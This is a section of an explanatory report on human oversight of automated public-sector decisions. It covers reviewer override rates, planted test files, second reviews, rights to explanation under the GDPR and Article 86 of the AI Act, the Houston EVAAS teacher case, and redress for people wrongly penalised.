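| The agency allots enough time for each file | Research shows that time pressure does harm, but the number of minutes is a judgement |
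| Elena records her reasons, whether or not she agrees with the flag | Judgement, with indirect support from research on accountability |
| The agency does not penalise her for overriding | Judgement, with indirect support from the Joint Research Centre's study |
| Elena can have the system halted | Judgement, although the AI Act requires it |

The system should show reviewers the evidence before the score. Some radiologists assess a scan before they see the software's result, and research cited by the EDPS suggests that this can reduce automation bias. Elena would open the wage record before seeing the score and write, "Paid in March, but when did she do the work?" Her note would also let the agency see how often the score changes her mind.

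Even with the score hidden, Elena knows that the software flagged every file she receives. The agency could mix in unflagged files, but she would then be reading the private records of people nobody suspects. The agency would therefore need a lawful basis and should keep the number of such files small.

The EDPS reports one study in which explanations reduced automation bias, especially when the task was hard, the explanation was simple and people had an incentive to get the answer right. But it also cites research that supports Green's warning that explanations can increase misplaced trust. An explanation is probably most useful if it directs Elena to a fact she can check. The screen could include a link to the wage record, a warning that the record shows only the date of payment, and a note that one in seven flags of this kind has proved correct.

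According to the EDPS, many scholars would go further and, when the stakes are high, use only models simple enough for people to follow. The EDPS also cites research showing that people have less automation bias if they encounter the system's failures during training. Elena's training should therefore include old files in which late wages led to a false flag.

Elena telephones the claimant, Nadia, who sends a payslip dated January. The argument for contacting the claimant comes from cases such as the British child benefit scheme, where officials stopped payments before asking any questions.

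Reviewing each of the 5,850 flags in the earlier fraud example for half an hour would take 2,925 hours, which is a little under two full-time staff if each works 1,600 hours a year. Telephone calls and missing documents would add to that. An agency can easily compare the cost of this staff time with the money it expects to recover, and it should do so before it buys the software.

**Recorded reasons.** The EDPS suggests that operators may have to explain why they reject an output. If only rejections need an explanation, agreeing is quicker, and a tired operator may agree for that reason. Operators should write a few sentences of explanation whether they accept or reject the output.

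**Freedom to override.** The agency can retrain an investigator whose overrides are often wrong, but it should be just as concerned about investigators who often accept false flags. If managers examine only overrides, investigators will learn that agreeing with the software is safer.

**Power to halt.** Suppose Nadia's flag is the third this week caused by late wages. As in Allegheny County, a sensible decision about one file doesn't fix the fault for everyone else. Elena needs to be able to call a named person who can put every flag of this kind on hold the same day, while the claimants' payments continue. I would not let individual investigators shut down the whole system alone, because one person's mistake could stop the agency from finding real fraud. A narrower hold is easier to justify, and the words "appropriate and proportionate" in Article 14 seem to allow it.

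### Two reviewers with the same override rate

The override rate is the easiest figure for an agency to collect when checking whether this procedure works, but a very good reviewer and a useless one can have the same rate.

Suppose Clara and Bruno each review 1,000 recommendations, 100 of which are wrong, and each overrides 50. Clara chooses hers by reading the files carefully, while Bruno picks his at random.

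| | Clara | Bruno |
|---|---|---|
| Override rate | 5% | 5% |
| Errors caught | 45 | About 5 |
| Correct recommendations overturned | 5 | About 45 |
| Errors in the final decisions | 60 | About 140 |

Clara reduces errors by 40% and Bruno increases them by 40%, but a manager who looked only at the override rate could not tell them apart. According to the EDPS, an audit of VioGén, a Spanish system that assesses the risk of domestic violence, found that police followed the system's recommendations in 95% of cases. Clara and Bruno have the same rate of agreement, so we can't tell from the rate alone whether the officers were exercising judgement.

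Setting a minimum override rate would make things worse, because Bruno could meet it without opening a file. The right rate also depends on the system. Most of the 5,850 fraud flags are wrong, so an investigator who rejected only 5% of them would leave more than 4,600 innocent people under suspicion. An extreme rate, or a sudden change in the rate, is a good reason to examine some files, but a normal rate doesn't prove that the reviews are sound.

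### Planted test cases

Airport security uses Threat Image Projection, which inserts pictures of fictional weapons and other threats into the X-ray images that screeners are checking. Screeners then learn at once whether they spotted the threat. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) suggests that similar technology could keep overseers alert, since people pay less attention when failures are rare. It could be especially useful for bank analysts who check sanctions alerts, because some of them may never see a true match.

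A benefits agency could build test files from old cases with established answers, after changing the personal details. If it gave Clara and Bruno 20 wrong recommendations each, Clara should catch about nine and Bruno about one. The agency would also need to include correct recommendations, because otherwise a reviewer could get a perfect score by rejecting everything. Forty test files at half an hour each would take each reviewer 20 hours, in addition to the time needed to write them.

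Small tests are unreliable for comparing reviewers of similar ability. Suppose one reviewer catches 80% of errors and another catches 60%. On a test with ten errors, the weaker reviewer would do at least as well as the stronger one about 22% of the time. An agency should not discipline anyone on so little evidence, but it could combine reviewers' results to see how well the whole team is doing.

Planted files also can't test everything. Elena cleared Nadia by telephoning her, and a planted file can't test that step unless the agency employs someone to play the claimant. The files contain only errors that their writers thought of, so they might not reveal a new fault. Staff should know that the agency uses planted files. The agency must keep these files separate from its live systems so that a test never sends a real person a demand for money.

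### Independent second reviews

Using real files avoids some of these problems. A second investigator can decide a sample of past cases again without seeing the first investigator's conclusion. The EDPS calls this the parallel form of the "four-eyes principle". In the sequential form, the second person knows the first decision and confirms or challenges it. This is quicker, but knowing the first decision may influence the second.

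Checking overrides takes little time and shows whose are unreliable. If the second investigator is always right, she will disagree with about one in ten of Clara's overrides and nine in ten of Bruno's. Checking ten files from each, at half an hour a file, would usually be enough to show that Bruno's overrides are mostly wrong.

Finding the errors that a reviewer accepted takes much more work. Clara and Bruno each accepted 950 recommendations, and 55 of Clara's and 95 of Bruno's were wrong. If the second investigator checked a random sample of 100 acceptances from each, they would expect to find about six errors for Clara and ten for Bruno. That would take 50 hours per reviewer, and the difference could easily be due to chance. Planted cases measure missed errors more efficiently, so an agency would do well to use both methods.

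The EDPS recommends a sample that represents different groups of people, with more scrutiny of risky or uncertain cases. If an agency oversamples these cases, it must adjust for that when it estimates its overall error rate. It should also complete the second review before any penalty takes effect, so that the review can help the person concerned as well as measure errors.

If two investigators disagree and neither is obviously right, someone more senior may have to settle the case. Two investigators can also agree and both be wrong, for example if they apply an unlawful rule such as Robodebt's averaging. The EDPS therefore recommends regular external audits of the people as well as the software. It also describes a proposal by Laux to rotate the auditors so that they don't get too close to the organisation. Under the same proposal, tests of how well the organisation's human oversight performs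 would be published.

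## How can an affected person find out about a decision and challenge it?

Audits and second reviews can find an agency's mistakes without help from the people affected. If these checks miss a mistake, the affected person has to discover it and persuade someone to correct it.

Suppose Marek, the driver whom a city's software fined €60, did have a parking permit. He changed cars in April and told the city his new number plate, but its list still shows the old one. The letter gives no reason beyond "no valid permit". To get his money back, he must work out what went wrong, show the mistake to someone who can cancel the fine, and appeal if that person refuses.

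### The letter and the file

A good notice would tell Marek what the city decided, that software made the decision, and how and by when he can object. The GDPR doesn't fully guarantee this. The city must disclose that it makes automated decisions and explain their logic, but it might do so in a general privacy notice that Marek didn't read when he applied for his permit two years ago. National law largely determines what the letter imposing the fine must contain.

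Notices also fail in simpler ways. Claimants in Michigan alleged that the agency sent questions to online accounts they had stopped checking, and Foodinho didn't tell riders in its standard message that they could contest a block. People whom a system has only flagged often receive no notice.

Marek can ask for a copy of the data the city holds about him, which would reveal the old number plate. The city normally has a month to answer. If he has only 14 days to object to the fine, he must object before he knows what went wrong. The city could let him see the mistake immediately by writing, "We found no permit for this car. Your permit is registered to a different number plate."

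### What counts as an explanation

The main European ruling on a person's right to reasons for an automated decision is the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025). A phone company refused a €10-a-month contract to a woman, CK, because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet rated her a poor risk. The agency told her that it had given certain social and demographic data "equal weighting", and claimed that the rest was a trade secret.

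An Austrian court ruled in October 2019 that the agency had not explained enough. The ruling became final, but the agency gave CK no further information. The City of Vienna, which had to enforce the ruling, decided that the agency had complied, so CK went to court again. The Vienna administrative court saw clear signs that the agency's information was wrong. The score the agency had sent her showed very good credit, yet she had been refused on the basis of an assessment that she was not creditworthy enough for a payment of €10 a month.

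The Vienna court asked what the GDPR means by "meaningful information about the logic involved". In February 2025 the Court of Justice answered that CK can demand an explanation of the "procedure and principles actually applied" to her data. The explanation must be concise and easy to understand, and show her which data the agency used. Its main purpose is to let her give her point of view and contest the decision.

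A bare formula does not meet this test. Suppose the agency had sent CK an invented one:

score = 600 + 2a − 35m + 4r

Here *a* is her age, *m* is the number of times she has moved house recently, and *r* is a rating for her street. CK could not tell from this why she had failed. A far more useful explanation would be, "You scored 575 and needed 600. We recorded three moves. With two, you would have scored 610." If she had moved only twice, she would then know to dispute the number of moves.

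The court suggested that this second kind of explanation, which shows how different data would have changed the result, could be enough. It also ruled out a detailed description of every step in the calculation and held that an organisation must explain itself even when its system is complicated.

Explanations of what would have changed the result can mislead people when the model is complex, according to *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (2026). A loan applicant who is told that a higher income would have been enough may take two years to reach that income, then find that it is no longer enough because she is two years older. This matters less for penalties, where the person usually wants to dispute a past fact. But if several facts could each have changed the result, the agency might mention a correct one and leave out the one it got wrong.

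Under the ruling, if a company believes that an explanation would reveal a trade secret or somebody else's personal data, it must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the interests on both sides and decides how much the person may see. Austrian law generally refused access whenever it would compromise a trade secret, but the court held that the GDPR does not allow such a blanket rule.

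It is less clear how CK could detect an explanation that was easy to understand but false. An expert in Vienna had recommended giving her the formula, the value the agency assigned her for each factor, and a list of scores calculated in the same way over a year, so that she could check for consistency. The Court of Justice did not make these disclosures a minimum requirement. It returned the case to Vienna more than five years after CK had won an order that was supposed to be enforceable.

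### Article 86 of the AI Act

The right in CK applies only to solely automated decisions. *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making* (2025) reports that many scholars doubt the right's effectiveness, partly because so many decisions fall outside it. The Uber driver who had an interview before losing his account got no explanation because the decision was not solely automated.

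Article 86 of the AI Act covers some of these decisions. Suppose Elena, the investigator, had relied on a flag from an AI system and wrongly decided that Nadia's late wages made her ineligible for housing benefit. According to the European Commission's *Article 86*, Nadia could ask the agency what part the AI played and what the main elements of the decision were.

| | GDPR | AI Act, Article 86 |
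|---|---|---|
| Human's role | No meaningful part in the decision | A person may have made the decision |
| Systems | Any automated processing of personal data | High-risk AI on the Act's list, except in critical infrastructure |
| Effect | Legal or similarly significant | The same, if the person considers it harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights |
| Explanation | How the system used the person's data to reach the result | The AI's role and the main elements of the decision |
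| Start | May 2018 | August 2026 on its face, but arguably December 2027 |

The start date is uncertain because of how legislators postponed the Act's other duties. The amended timetable in ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 113 AI Act Entry into force and application* does not delay Article 86, so it should have applied since 2 August 2026. But the rules that classify listed systems as high-risk start on 2 December 2027. Nadia's agency could argue that no listed system is legally high-risk until then, so it owes her no explanation. She could reply that legislators specified which parts to postpone and did not include Article 86. A court will probably have to decide. Consumers have had little warning of this uncertainty. The *Enlightenment 4.0 Consumer manual* (2025) from the Sozialministerium, Austria's social affairs ministry, gives August 2026 as the date because the ministry wrote it before the amendment.

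Article 86 applies only where EU law does not already provide the same right. The research programme AlgoSoc argues that it may therefore have limited practical effect alongside the GDPR. BEUC, the European consumer organisation, insists in *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026) that explanations must allow people to challenge decisions effectively. But Article 86 does not itself oblige anyone to reconsider a decision. If Nadia learned that the system had counted January's wages in March, she would still need an ordinary appeal to get her benefit back.

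### Britain's four safeguards in use

In the UK, people who have a right to an explanation of a decision also have a right to have it reconsidered. Suppose that, despite DWP's promises, software alone had given Joan a £50 penalty for carelessness about her savings. The ICO's draft guidance describes what should happen next.

The department must give her information about the decision in her case, and repeating its general privacy notice is not enough. It should name the factors that counted against her and mention any data it used from another organisation, in this case her bank. It should also tell her, in the same letter, how to challenge the penalty.

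Joan can then make **representations**, which means giving her side and adding evidence. She could send proof of her compensation payment.

If she asks for human intervention, the reviewer should consider both the original data and her new evidence, so confirming that her balance was over the limit would not be enough.

Joan can also **contest** the penalty, and the department must have a process for that. The ICO recognises that people may use the last three rights together, so one letter should be enough. The department must act on it within a month, or within three months if the request is complex.

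Three months is tolerable for a £50 penalty but not for the loss of someone's whole income, and the draft does not tell organisations to suspend a penalty while they review it. It also does not require an independent reviewer, so Joan's letter could go to a colleague of the person who set up the software. Erskine-Fox explains in *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world* that the new safeguards are not retroactive, so they do not cover decisions made before 5 February 2026.

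The law firm A&O Shearman's *ICO publishes guidance regarding regulatory expectations* reports that the ICO found serious deficiencies in the safeguards and transparency of automated recruitment. If an organisation ignores someone, they can complain to the ICO. However, Computer Weekly's *UK data regulator slammed over lack of action on complaints* (2026) reports that critics have accused the regulator of ignoring thousands of data protection complaints and threatened it with legal action.

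### Due process and the Houston teachers

The US Constitution bars public bodies from taking away someone's life, liberty or property without "due process of law", and property can include a benefit or a secure job. In *Mathews v Eldridge* (1976), the Supreme Court set out how to decide what process is due.

The government had stopped George Eldridge's disability benefit. Before the payments ended, he could reply in writing, but he wanted a hearing. The court weighed how much he stood to lose, the risk of a mistake and how far a hearing would reduce it, and the government's interests, including cost. It ruled against him, partly because medical reports were fairly reliable evidence and he could have a full hearing later and receive the missed payments if he won. Six years earlier, it had required a hearing before officials cut off welfare payments, because people who qualify for welfare may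 have nothing else to live on.

The risk of a mistake is especially important for automated penalties, but an agency can't estimate that risk if it has never tested its software. Between 2011 and 2015, Houston's school district rated teachers partly with EVAAS, a program owned by the software company SAS. The district had never tested the program. EVAAS compared the progress of a teacher's pupils in standardised tests with the state average, then divided the difference by its standard error, a measure of statistical uncertainty. A result below −2 put the teacher in the lowest of five bands.

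Suppose a teacher's pupils fell 4 points short of the average. With a standard error of 2.01, she would score −1.99 and avoid the lowest band, but with a standard error of 1.99, she would score −2.01 and fall into it. The district wanted to keep no more than 15% of the teachers it rated ineffective, so a difference of only 0.02 in the standard error could threaten her job.

SAS kept its code secret from the teachers and the district, and the district did not check the scores. The teachers' expert could not reproduce the scores, even with far more access than an ordinary teacher had. If the district found an error in one teacher's data, it would have to pay to rerun the analysis for everyone, which could change other teachers' scores. A teacher therefore could not verify her own score without all the other teachers' data.

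The teacher was entitled to a hearing where she could bring a representative, question witnesses and present evidence. In the *Amended Summary Judgment Opinion* (2017) of the US District Court for the Southern District of Texas, Judge Stephen Smith found these rights inadequate on the evidence before him, because a teacher could not show an error in a score she had no means of testing. He relied on a 1982 case about two air traffic controllers who lost their jobs over drug tests and could not have their urine samples retested because the samples had been destroyed.

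Smith did not think SAS had to reveal its secrets. He wrote that if secret scores made a fair hearing impossible, the remedy was to overturn the district's policy. He rejected the teachers' separate claim that the scores were too flawed to be a rational measure, because the constitution allows governments to use "blunt tools".

His ruling let the due process claim continue without deciding it. The district settled that October. *Good News VAM Is Dead in Houston* (Ravitch, 2017) reproduces the union's announcement that the district would not use the scores to dismiss teachers who could not independently test or challenge them. The district also paid $237,000 towards legal costs, according to the national teachers' union, the AFT.

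The Houston ruling need not conflict with the European one. The Court of Justice held that a formula was not enough for CK. The Houston teachers already had plain descriptions of how EVAAS worked, but they needed the code and data to check whether it had worked correctly. Someone facing a serious penalty may need both a short explanation, so that she knows what to dispute, and an expert who can test the calculation.

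Due process does not normally bind private companies, so an American driver whose app blocks him cannot use the teachers' argument.

### Getting compensation

If Marek's appeal succeeded, he would get his €60 back but no compensation for his time. Under the GDPR, he can claim compensation if a breach of the regulation harmed him. In a 2023 case against the Austrian postal service, the EU's Court of Justice held that the person must prove damage, not just a breach, though the damage need not be serious. In September 2025, in a case against Quirin Privatbank, a German bank, the court accepted that fear or annoyance can count as damage if the person proves that the breach caused it.

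Even if Marek could prove he was annoyed, a lawyer would probably cost more than he would win. Small claims become practical when many people bring them together, as they did in the Robodebt and Michigan cases. Compensation that agencies pay voluntarily can be small. HMRC's payments after it suspended child benefit averaged about £63 a person.

Article 86 of the AI Act does not mention compensation. The Sozialministerium's *Wissenschaftliches Rechtsgutachten Art. 86 KI-VO*, a legal opinion, discusses possible claims under other laws, including the GDPR and Austria's equal treatment act.

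### Would reasons help offenders?

Investigators object that explanations teach offenders how to avoid detection, and they are sometimes right. If a tax authority revealed that it checked every cash deposit above €5,000, a trader who was hiding income could deposit €4,900. A suspect who learned too early that a system had flagged them could also destroy evidence. It is hard to tell how often this would happen, since an agency cannot easily count the offenders it fails to catch.

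The objection is much weaker when the agency has finished investigating and wants to impose a penalty. Telling Nadia "Your employer reported wages in March" gives her something to answer but would not help a fraudster much, because he already knows about his job and cannot alter his employer's records. The agency can give this reason and still keep secret the thresholds it uses to select cases.

The GDPR lets national law restrict people's rights to information, for example to protect criminal investigations. Any restriction must be necessary and proportionate, so an investigator cannot withhold reasons just because she would prefer to. The legislation must, where relevant, define the restriction's scope and include safeguards against abuse. People are also entitled to know about the restriction unless that would defeat its purpose.

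A court or regulator could examine secret criteria privately, as the Court of Justice requires for trade secrets. This would help establish whether the secrecy was justified, but it would not replace a reply from the person concerned. A judge who read only Joan's file would have no reason to ask about compensation.

### The people who never object

Houston's teachers had a right to a hearing, but many may have seen no point in using it. Their union identified 12 members whose contracts the district had ended over low scores between 2012 and 2014. All 12 resigned, retired or moved to another post without going through termination proceedings.

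Appeal figures are easy to misread when few people appeal. In *Mathews*, the two sides cited reversal rates from 3.3% to 58.6%, depending on which decisions they counted. The high figure covered only people who had lost an internal reconsideration and appealed again. In an overall rate, every decision that nobody appealed counts as correct, even if it was wrong.

Paying can be sensible even for an innocent person. Suppose Marek's city accepts €30 instead of the full €60 if he pays within two weeks. If he thinks he has a 40% chance of winning an objection, objecting would cost him €36 on average (60% of €60), so he would do better to pay. If he thinks his chance is 70%, objecting would cost €18 on average, saving him €12 for perhaps two hours' work.

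Better letters might even make the figures harder to interpret. *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (Abiri, 2026) cites research showing that people are more willing to accept an unfavourable decision if the authority explains it in terms they understand. That is welcome if the decision is right, but a clear and courteous letter could also persuade someone to pay a penalty she doesn't owe.

An agency can learn more by checking decisions that nobody challenged. Suppose the city issues 10,000 fines, 200 drivers object, and reviewers cancel 120. The city could claim an error rate of 1.2% of all fines, while a critic could claim 60% of challenged fines. If staff checked a random 200 of the 9,800 unchallenged fines and found eight mistakes, they could estimate that about 392 of the 9,800 were wrong, although so small a sample leaves a wide margin of error.

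Successful challenges can also help people who did not object. The ICO advises organisations to monitor the results of human reviews, because a system may be faulty if reviewers often change its decisions. Abiri recommends remedies that correct the rules as well as individual outcomes. When Marek proves that the city failed to record his new number plate, the city should look for every driver who reported a new plate that spring, cancel any fines issued by mistake and return the money without waiting for them to write in.
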